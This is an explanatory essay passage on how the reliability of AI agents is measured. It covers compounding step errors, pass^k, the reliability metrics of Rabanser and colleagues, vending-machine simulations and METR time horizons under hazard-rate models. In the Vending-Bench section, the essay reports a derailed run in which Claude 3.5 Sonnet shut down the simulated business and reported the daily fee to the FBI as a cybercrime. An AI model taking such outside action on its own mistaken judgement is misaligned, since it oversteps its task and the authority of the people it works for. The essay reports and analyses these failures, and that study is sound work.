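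The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. The training may have made them produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The harness also deleted their earlier reasoning, which may have helped because each turn's reasoning started afresh. Asking Gemma3 models without this training to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. Neither did telling models to check their previous total, which used up context and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Gemma3-12B continued for longer when it was shown only the latest turns, but the gain could come from seeing fewer past errors or from the shorter context.

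Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These four models all date from 2025. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps.

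It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. A coding agent can see from failing tests that it has made an error, but an agent keeping a running total gets no such sign. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of those on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). I'd treat these shares as rough because they come from looking for repeated mistakes, and an agent that still misunderstands the task may repeat a mistake whether or not it can see its earlier attempts. Sinha and colleagues also caution that judging steps on these benchmarks is subjective.

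### Step scores and task scores on the web

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, published both kinds of score for agents that use websites. They collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites, with an average of 7.3 actions each, and saved copies of the pages. The scoring works as in *OmniGUI*, and a step is right if the model chooses both the right element on the page and the right operation. The results below are for new tasks on sites that also appear in the training data:

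| Model | Steps right | Tasks with every step right | Step score to the power 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Flan-T5 L | 50.3% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 (50 tasks) | 36.2% | 2.0% | 0.06% |

A model that got half its steps right completed about one task in twenty, which is more than the multiplication rule predicts. Recovery can't explain the difference, because one wrong step fails the task. Accuracy after the agent's own errors (p₁) can't explain it either, because the model's history never contains its own errors. The likely reason is that tasks differ, with short and easy ones supplying most of the successes. Of the two Flan-T5 models, the one with higher step accuracy completed fewer of the 252 tasks (13 against 18), but a gap that small may be chance.

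Offline scores like these can be too high, but they can also be too low because they count valid alternatives as mistakes, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent chooses a good action 95% of the time, but one in ten of those good actions differs from the demonstration. Its measured step score is 85.5%. Over seven steps, its measured success rate would be 33%, even though it takes seven good actions in a row 70% of the time.

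Recorded answers also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that 47% of 650 Mind2Web tasks were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. They built a successor, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Agents can take any route, make mistakes and go back, and human graders judge the outcome. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, the most of the six agents they tested. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later covered 22 combinations of model settings and harness on the same benchmark. The best, GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness, reached 42.3%.

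The successor is more realistic because it uses live sites, but it has no step score, since a live site has no single correct action to compare the agent's action with. Under the multiplication rule, 61% success on an eight-step task corresponds to a per-step accuracy of 94%, but Operator's true accuracy may have been lower because it could undo a wrong click. The rise from 5.2% to 61% reflects both better models and a more forgiving, more accurate test, and the two benchmarks alone can't show how much each contributed.

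### Warning signs in failing coding runs

If an agent's past affects its accuracy, a run that will fail might look different before it ends. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for runs where the agent notes a conflict and then carries on without resolving it. In one run, the agent had to recover a causal diagram in which a node called U has no parents, but its algorithm produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, simply reversed both arrows, and failed the task.

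Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for this pattern in 44 runs of a Qwen3.5-35B agent on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

The signal has clear limits. The first flag in a failing run typically came 84% of the way through, with nine reasoning steps left. Almost half of the failures had no flag. Counting words such as "but" and "wait" separated failures from successes about as well as the flags did. With a second model, Gemma4-31B, the failure rates were 75% and 55%, a difference that could easily be chance, though 13 of those 43 runs contained no written reasoning to search. Pandya and colleagues also did not check the flags against human judgement.

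The result is relevant to *memoryless* models of failure, such as the multiplication rule with a constant p. In these models, every run that has not yet gone wrong has the same chance of going wrong at the next step, whatever came before. If that rule held for all the runs, and the flags appeared before anything had gone wrong, flagged and unflagged runs with the same number of steps left should fail equally often.

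Neither condition is certain. Hard tasks could produce both more flags and more failures, even if each task had its own constant error rate. A flag may also mark the decisive error itself, since ignoring a contradiction is often a wrong step, and the multiplication rule already implies that a run fails after a single wrong step. The restart method of Shen and colleagues could distinguish these explanations. If agents that were restarted just before a flag succeeded less often than agents restarted at the same point in unflagged runs on the same task, something earlier in the history would be lowering their chances. If their chances fell only at the flagged step, the flag would be marking an ordinary error.

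## Variation between tasks and between runs

When tasks differ in difficulty, the average per-step error rate can mispredict the overall success rate, even if every task follows the multiplication rule exactly. Suppose an agent that cannot repair errors has a per-step error rate of 0.001 on half its tasks and 0.019 on the other half. Its mean error rate is 0.01, which predicts 37% success over 100 steps. But the agent finishes 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, an average of 53%.

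| Steps | Easy half | Hard half | True average | Prediction from the mean error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 14.7% | 52.6% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | effectively 0 | 18.4% | 0.004% |

The gap follows from *Jensen's inequality*: on a curve that bends upwards, the average of the values is at least as high as the value at the average. The curve pⁿ bends upwards for any n above 1, so

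average of pⁿ ≥ (average of p)ⁿ

with equality only if p is the same for every task. If p has a standard deviation of σ between tasks, the true average exceeds the prediction by a factor of roughly 1 + n(n − 1)σ²/(2p²). In the example σ is 0.009, which gives a factor of 1.41 at 100 steps, close to the true 1.44. The correction grows with the square of the task length, which is why it hardly matters at 10 steps.

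Differences between the steps of a single task, by contrast, make success slightly less likely than average per-step accuracy would suggest. If every task contained 50 easy steps with 99.9% accuracy and 50 hard ones with 98.1%, success would be 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.981⁵⁰, or 36.5%. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the hard steps are spread over all tasks or concentrated in some of them.

Differences in difficulty between tasks complicate the use of pⁿ as a null model. An evaluator who pools steps from all the tasks, predicts 37% and observes 53% might conclude that the agent repaired some of its mistakes when it repaired none. Calculating pⁿ for each task, or each group of similar tasks, and averaging the results avoids this error. Mixed difficulty can also make the failure rate seem to decline during a run, because the runs on hard tasks drop out first.

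### Repeated attempts

An agent that succeeds on 60% of a benchmark might have a 60% chance on every task, or it might always solve the same 60% of tasks and never the rest. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, but several attempts can. Evaluators use two measures:

- *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- *pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks.

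If attempts are independent and succeed with probability s on a given task, that task contributes 1 − (1 − s)^k to pass@k and s^k to pass^k. The two hypothetical agents then differ enormously:

| | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The erratic agent is better when there is a way to recognise a good result, such as a test suite for code, because a user can keep trying until one attempt passes. Retries don't help the consistent agent, because if one attempt at a task fails, the others do too. The same problem also weakens voting. But users of the consistent agent can learn which tasks to give it.

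An evaluator never knows s exactly. With m attempts at a task, of which c succeed, the unbiased estimates are

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The pass^k formula is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 10 attempts, there are 120 groups of three, of which 20 contain only successes and 4 only failures, so pass^3 is 17% and pass@3 is 97%. Cubing the observed 60% would give a pass^3 of 22%, which is too high on average, again because of Jensen's inequality.

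Two attempts per task are enough to separate the two kinds of variation. The difference pass^1 − pass^2 is the average of s(1 − s), which measures variation between runs of the same task. The difference pass^2 − (pass^1)² is the variance of s between tasks. The two quantities add up to 0.24 for both agents in the table. The erratic agent's variation is all between runs, while the other agent's is all between tasks.

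*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company needs to handle the same request correctly every time. The agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model, follows a written policy and changes a database through tools. A run succeeds if the final database matches the only acceptable outcome and the replies contain the required information. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was only about 25%.

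That drop became a standard illustration of unreliable agents, and it is a bad result for a shop. But much of the variation must have been between tasks, because GPT-4o's pass^8 would have been 1.9% if it had had a 61% chance of success on every task. The results would fit, for example, if it succeeded every time on a quarter of the tasks and 48% of the time on each of the rest. Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed from run to run.

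The notation is easy to confuse. Khanal and colleagues cite the 25% figure as "pass@8", but pass@8 can never be lower than the success rate of a single attempt.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The success rate also leaves out whether an agent copes with a reworded request, knows when it has failed, or does damage when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics for them:

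| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in (1) outcome, (2) mix of actions, (3) order of actions and (4) cost and time |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy that survives (5) tool faults, (6) changed data formats and tool interfaces, and (7) reworded instructions |
| Predictability | (8) Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rate; (9) discrimination, the chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure; (10) Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome |
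| Safety | (11) Share of tasks without a rule violation; (12) severity of the violations that occur |

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The original airline set has 50 tasks, but an earlier audit had found mistakes in the other 24. Such mistakes also distort measures of variation, because a task with a wrong answer key looks like one the agent consistently fails.

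Rabanser and colleagues had each model attempt each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero where the model allowed it. Runs still differed, for reasons such as rounding in parallel computation.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low, and many models remained sensitive to rewording, even though most handled injected tool faults well. On GAIA, some of the newest models had become worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

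Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that small models fail the hard tasks every time, since consistent failure also earns a high score. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the agent's success rate on a task, so an agent scores 1 on a task whether it always succeeds or always fails. If a new model raises success on a hard task from 2% to 50%, consistency on that task falls from 0.92 to zero.

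Five runs are also a small sample for this metric. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0.04, but the formula would give it 0.23 on average, because five attempts often agree more than a 60% chance would suggest.

The main comparison has a similar weakness. The overall score is the mean of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and two of the three robustness metrics had little room to rise because they were already near their maximum for most models. This partly explains why reliability rose less than accuracy. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is firmer evidence, and it was substantial for every model. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averages can hide rare, severe failures. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would still get a high mean.

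Their conference paper corrects an error in the consistency formula of an earlier preprint, so figures from the two versions may not be comparable. The *Key Findings* page on the project's Princeton University website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists the same main conclusions. It also reports that an agent's scores vary substantially between benchmarks, so an agent that is reliable on open-ended research may not be reliable in customer service.

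### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues studied how repeated success changes with task length. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, single-attempt success averaged 76.3% for tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% for 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% for 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% for longer tasks.

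They conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, and attribute this to errors that are positively correlated between steps. Their test treats a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours as four times as long as a short one, so a model's success rate on it should be its short-task rate to the fourth power. They report two comparisons, Qwen3 30B at this length and Mistral Nemo on 5-to-30-minute tasks, where they use the square. Applying the fourth power to all ten models gives a different picture:

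| Model | Up to 5 minutes | Predicted, 30 minutes to 2 hours | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted. The average prediction is 46%, higher than the 34% obtained by raising the models' average of 76.3% to the fourth power, because the models differ and Jensen's inequality applies across them as well.

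This does not refute their reading, however. The short tasks also differ from one another, which raises the correct prediction further. In the extreme case, where a model always or never solves a given kind of task, independent errors would leave success at 76% at any task length. The correct prediction therefore lies between 46% and 76%, and the observed 50.5% could be above or below it. Determining which would require success rates for each task and better step counts. The fourfold increase in length is also doubtful, since Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes can need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of similar duration.

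Their theoretical argument, however, is wrong. Clustered errors leave more runs flawless, but their upper limit on the chance that every step is right falls as the correlation between errors rises. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, both are right 90% of the time, yet their formula gives an upper limit of 75%. An agent's tendency to persist in a mistake can't explain a steeper decline either, because it doesn't change the share of flawless runs.

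A steeper decline would require harder steps in longer tasks, or accuracy that falls as the context grows. Khanal and colleagues found some evidence of harder steps, though they interpret it as a correlation. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%.

The overall averages also combine very different kinds of work. On a partial-credit score from 0 to 1, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Models with similar scores on short tasks could also diverge on longer ones. Llama 3.3 70B's success rate fell from 74.7% on the shortest tasks to 54.5% on the longest, while Qwen3 30B's fell from 75.8% to 34.3%.

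Another of Khanal and colleagues' findings follows largely from how variance is calculated. For the four strongest models, success rates varied about two and a half times as much between long tasks as between short ones, while for the weakest models they varied less between long tasks. The researchers call high variance on long tasks "a capability signature", but the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with success rate s is s(1 − s), which is largest at 50% and small near 0% or 100%. The strong models' success rates fell from about 93% on short tasks to about 80% on long ones. By this formula alone, that drop would raise their variance by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8.

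### Good runs and derailed runs

Some agent tasks are scored by degree rather than as a success or failure. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices and has the machine refilled. Its score is its final net worth. Every run begins in the same situation, so differences among a model's five runs can't be due to differences between tasks.

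Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But its worst run made no sales and ended with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, a modest profit, but none of its five runs ended near that figure. Four failed within days without selling anything, so they must have ended between $476, its lowest score, and $500. The fifth must then have reached roughly $860 to $955.

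Runs usually derailed after a small mistake. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, tried to stock the machine and got an error. The business could still have recovered if the agent had checked again later, but the agents acted on their own explanations for the problem instead. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.

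Backlund and Petersson found that agents rarely recovered from such episodes, although a few did. Filling the context did not appear to trigger them, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its context had filled up. An agent that gets past the first deliveries can keep earning for months, while one that derails earns nothing and still pays the fee. One early mistake can therefore split the outcomes into two groups, and the mean mostly reflects the share of runs in each.

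These models are old, but averages are also misleading in later versions of the test. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models five times each through a simulated year of the same kind of business. Without disruptions such as faults or phishing, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro made an average profit of $495. Two of its runs went bankrupt, a $500 loss in this simulation, so the other three must have averaged about $1,160. With disruptions, Hy3 Preview made an average profit of $1,555, although only one of its five runs lasted the year. The simulator stopped the other four after 20 days without a successful order.

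Two agents with the same average result can differ in risk, even when every run finishes. In the setting with disruptions, GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed all their runs and made nearly the same average profit, $2,884 and $2,834. Cheng and colleagues' confidence intervals imply standard deviations between runs of about $360 for GLM 5.1 and $1,620 for Claude Opus 4.6, though five runs are too few to measure either precisely. A company with a thousand machines could treat the two as equivalent if their runs were independent, but the owner of a single machine gets only one run and would have good reason to prefer GLM 5.1.

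The official successor's only headline score is a mean. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, and a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. *CEO-Bench* (2026) reports an average of roughly $5,700 for Claude Fable 5. That average alone doesn't show whether the model needs a better strategy or fewer disastrous failures.

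A low mean can come from ordinary inefficiency rather than derailed runs. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents manage 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse, and four of the five models earned less than a simple rule-based program. They attribute much of the shortfall to the costs of storage, expired stock and paid visits to the machines, which used up the gains from better sales. Removing the worst runs would do little for an agent with that problem. If an agent instead closes the business in its third week, a better pricing strategy would not help much.

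## Time horizons and how the failure rate changes with task length

An agent's score on tasks of one length does not show how it would do on tasks ten times as long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the effect of task length with a *time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the agent itself may need only minutes.

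### METR's method

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for a later version with 228 tasks:

1. METR writes instructions for each task, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, and a program that scores the result.
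2. Software engineers attempt the task against the clock, typically about four times. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after 30 minutes and two hours would give one hour. For 29% of the tasks it lacks usable measurements and takes an expert's figure instead.
3. Each agent attempts the tasks several times without help. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the number as around eight runs per task.
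4. METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, separately for each agent.
5. It reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the curve.

If S(t) is the agent's probability of success on tasks that take a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(S / (1 − S)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects the agent's ability, and each doubling of the task length shrinks the odds by a factor of e^β. The odds are even at the 50% horizon, h = 2^(α/β), and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−ln 4/β).

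Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in METR's first results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.70, which is almost exactly ln 2, so every doubling of the task length halved the odds. For such an agent the equation simplifies to

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

and the success rate is 80% at a quarter of the 50% horizon, 33% at twice the horizon and 20% at four times.

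In the first results, 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, when it revised the task suite in January. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported much faster progress since then, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the earlier rate. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

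Horizons near the top of a task suite are rough estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the earlier suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the model had nearly saturated it. Estimates also depend on which tasks are included. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut this model's 50% horizon by 40%, though most other models' horizons hardly changed.

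### A constant hazard rate

The logistic curve describes how success declines with length but gives no reason for it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a reason, taken from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. A *hazard rate* is the rate at which runs that have not yet failed fail at a given point of the task. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

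S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then the agent's *half-life*. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is the multiplication rule with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Ord gives the same rationale for it, that a task is a long chain of subtasks and failing any of them fails the task.

The horizon for any other success rate q follows from the half-life:

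t = h × ln q / ln 0.5

For a half-life of one hour, the 80% horizon is 19 minutes, the 90% horizon is 9 minutes and the 99% horizon is 52 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon about tenfold.

Ord argued that the proposal fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter per agent instead of two. The proposal predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If the proposal is right, agents are probably bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, because an agent that recovered could fail a subtask and still complete the task.

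People did not fit this pattern, as their success rate in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half. At 12 hours, a constant hazard rate predicts about 6%, but their success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also noted that the curve pools people of different abilities. As with tasks of mixed difficulty, this pooling would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

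### A declining hazard rate

Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the proposal by fitting a curve in which the hazard rate can change. The Weibull distribution, which is common in medicine and reliability engineering, has the survival function

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

and the hazard rate

kλ^k × t^(k−1)

The scale parameter λ raises or lowers the hazard at every length. The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with length. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, it falls.

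Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model and for the human testers, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a k of 0.6, the curve implies a 5.8% chance of failure in the first human minute and 0.7% in the sixtieth. Under a constant hazard, the chance would be 1.1% in both. The human value also fits the anomaly in Ord's essay, since a k of 0.37 with 50% success at an hour and a half predicts 22% success at 12 hours.

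In response, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) drops the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ord was persuaded by finding k significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because the Weibull curve includes the constant-hazard curve as a special case and so always fits at least as well. In Ord's reading, k is near 0.6 for most agents and has changed little from older to newer models. Progress has come from lower values of λ. Halving λ doubles the horizon at every success rate, which is why METR's 50% and 80% horizons could grow at nearly the same pace.

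The fourteen models with k below 1 all attempted tasks from the same suite, so any peculiarity of those tasks could have lowered k for all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than fourteen independent results would be.

Like the fitted Weibull curve, the simplified logistic curve, 1/(1 + t/h), has a hazard rate that falls as tasks get longer. The rate is 1/(h + t), which drops to half its initial value by the 50% horizon. Steeper logistic curves have a hazard rate that rises at first but eventually falls. METR's own description of its data therefore already conflicted with a constant half-life.

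### The 99% horizon

Neither two-parameter curve fits clearly better. Hamilton's comparison favoured the Weibull curve for seven models and the logistic for seven, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the logistic. Yet Ord notes that the 99% horizon is about twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve. The table shows how this can happen, using curves that all have a 50% horizon of one hour:

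| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 25% | 0.4% |
| Logistic, β = ln 2 | 36 seconds | 15 minutes | 33% | 11% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 35% | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 41% | 22% |

The logistic curve and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 differ by at most about seven percentage points at any task length, which is hard to detect with noisy data on a few hundred tasks. But their 99% horizons differ twelvefold, and slightly different fits to real data can easily make that difference twentyfold.

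The gap arises because the two curves approach 100% success at different rates as tasks get shorter. For very short tasks, the logistic curve's failure rate is close to t/h, so a tenfold reduction in failures requires tasks one-tenth as long. The Weibull curve's failure rate is close to 0.69 × (t/h)^0.6, so the same reduction requires tasks 1/46 as long, because 10^(1/0.6) is about 46. Each further tenfold reduction in failures widens the gap between the curves by a factor of about 4.6. At 99.9% success, the task lengths for the two curves in the table differ more than fiftyfold.

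In both curves, the failure rate falls to zero as a power of t as task length t approaches zero, but with different exponents. Hamilton therefore overstates the contrast in criticising the logistic fit for making failures on short tasks vanish exponentially. Neither curve has a floor, a small chance of failure that remains however short the task is. A real agent may well have one, for example because the harness crashes in one run out of 200. An agent with a floor above 1% has no 99% horizon.

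More data on easy tasks would help to decide between the curves, but Hamilton estimates that detecting a difference at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. They would also have to be tasks for which a human time of three seconds is meaningful. The last row of the table, with a horizon of 0.04 seconds, is an extrapolation well past that point.

If the curve shapes measured on older models still apply, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes under a constant hazard, 16 minutes under the logistic curve and 84 seconds under the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6. A company that wants to hand over 15-minute jobs and tolerates a 1% failure rate therefore can't tell from the 50% horizon whether the agent is ready. It would have to run the agent on several hundred such jobs and count the failures. The highest and lowest estimates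 differ by a factor of roughly twenty, which is 4.3 doublings, or only about 16 months at the current pace.

### Improving agents or mixed tasks

Hamilton interprets the declining hazard rate as a sign that models "get better over time" during a task by overcoming problems along the way. On this reading, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing has understood the task and is less likely to fail in the second.

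METR's success rates cannot show whether an agent is less likely to fail in the fiftieth minute of a task than in the tenth, because they record whether each run succeeded but not when a failing run went wrong. The t in the curve is the length of the whole task, so a declining hazard means that success falls less between one-hour and two-hour tasks than a constant failure rate per minute would predict. The curve could flatten because agents recover from errors or because longer tasks are easier per minute.

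Pooling tasks of mixed difficulty has the same effect, and here the match with METR's curve can be exact. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard rate r, so that success on it declines as e^(−rt), and the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/h. The average success rate is then

∫ e^(−rt) × h e^(−rh) dr = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

with r running from zero to infinity. This is the simplified logistic curve. No agent in this example improves during a task or ever repairs a mistake.

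If hazard rates follow a log-normal distribution across tasks, Hamilton's pooled k of about 0.6 requires a standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 5.5, so a task one standard deviation harder than typical has 5.5 times the typical failure rate per minute. That spread is large but not absurd. Hamilton's human value of 0.37 would require a factor of about 25, which seems too large to come from differences between tasks alone, although the human data also mix people with different skills.

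One way to test this explanation is to run an AI on the same task several times. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often such runs all succeeded or all failed. If the time a task takes a person fully determined the AI's chance of success, and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would have a uniform outcome. The actual share was 83%. Two tasks that take a person equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a given AI, as the pooling explanation requires.

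Because so many sets are unanimous, an agent with a one-hour horizon probably solves some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Someone who uses it for one kind of work may therefore see a success rate close to zero or close to 100%.

Pooling probably accounts for a large part of the decline, but the evidence does not rule out that agents also improve during a run. A direct test would repeat the same task many times, find the point at which each failed run could no longer succeed, and check whether the hazard falls among the runs that still could. Similar tests on simple tasks have found that performance worsens instead. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, models without written reasoning became less accurate as a run went on, even before their first mistake.

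### Duration as a difficulty score

Jacob Hilton's alternative to the half-life model treats a task's duration as a measure of its difficulty, without using a hazard rate. Examiners do something similar when they rate students and questions on one scale and predict the chance of a right answer from the difference between the two ratings. If an agent's ability is α and the difficulty of a task of duration t is β log₂ t, applying the logistic function to the difference, α − β log₂ t, gives METR's equation.

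The half-life and difficulty views use the same equation but explain it differently. On the half-life view, an eight-hour task is hard because it contains eight hours' worth of chances to fail. On the difficulty view, it is hard for the same reasons it takes people a long time, such as needing deeper knowledge or a less obvious idea, and a single step may contain most of the difficulty. If the difficulty view is right, a long but routine task should be easier for an agent than its duration suggests.

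Testing agents on joined tasks would distinguish between the two explanations. An agent that solves half of all one-hour tasks should solve about 25% of randomly chosen pairs, if working on one task does not affect the other. METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows a success rate of about 33% on ordinary two-hour tasks. A typical two-hour task in the suite would then be easier than two unrelated one-hour tasks, perhaps because an agent that can handle the first half of a task can usually handle the second.

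Hamilton also notes that task length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's data. Long tasks tend to be hard, so a decline in success between one-hour and eight-hour tasks could come from more steps, harder steps, or both.

Nguyen and Fithian put the idea of a difficulty score to a statistical test. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks and replaced the straight line in the logistic equation with a flexible curve f, the same for all AIs:

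ln(S / (1 − S)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and METR's method assumes it is a straight line. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below the value f predicts from the task's duration, and accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family. The curves were fitted on some task families and their predictions tested on others. Both versions had better average scores than a logistic baseline on all twelve measures.

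The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly any harder for an AI than one that takes two. A constant hazard, meaning a fixed risk of failure per minute of human working time, can't explain this flat stretch. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 80% of two-minute tasks would complete only 0.8 to the power 15, or 3.5%, of 30-minute tasks.

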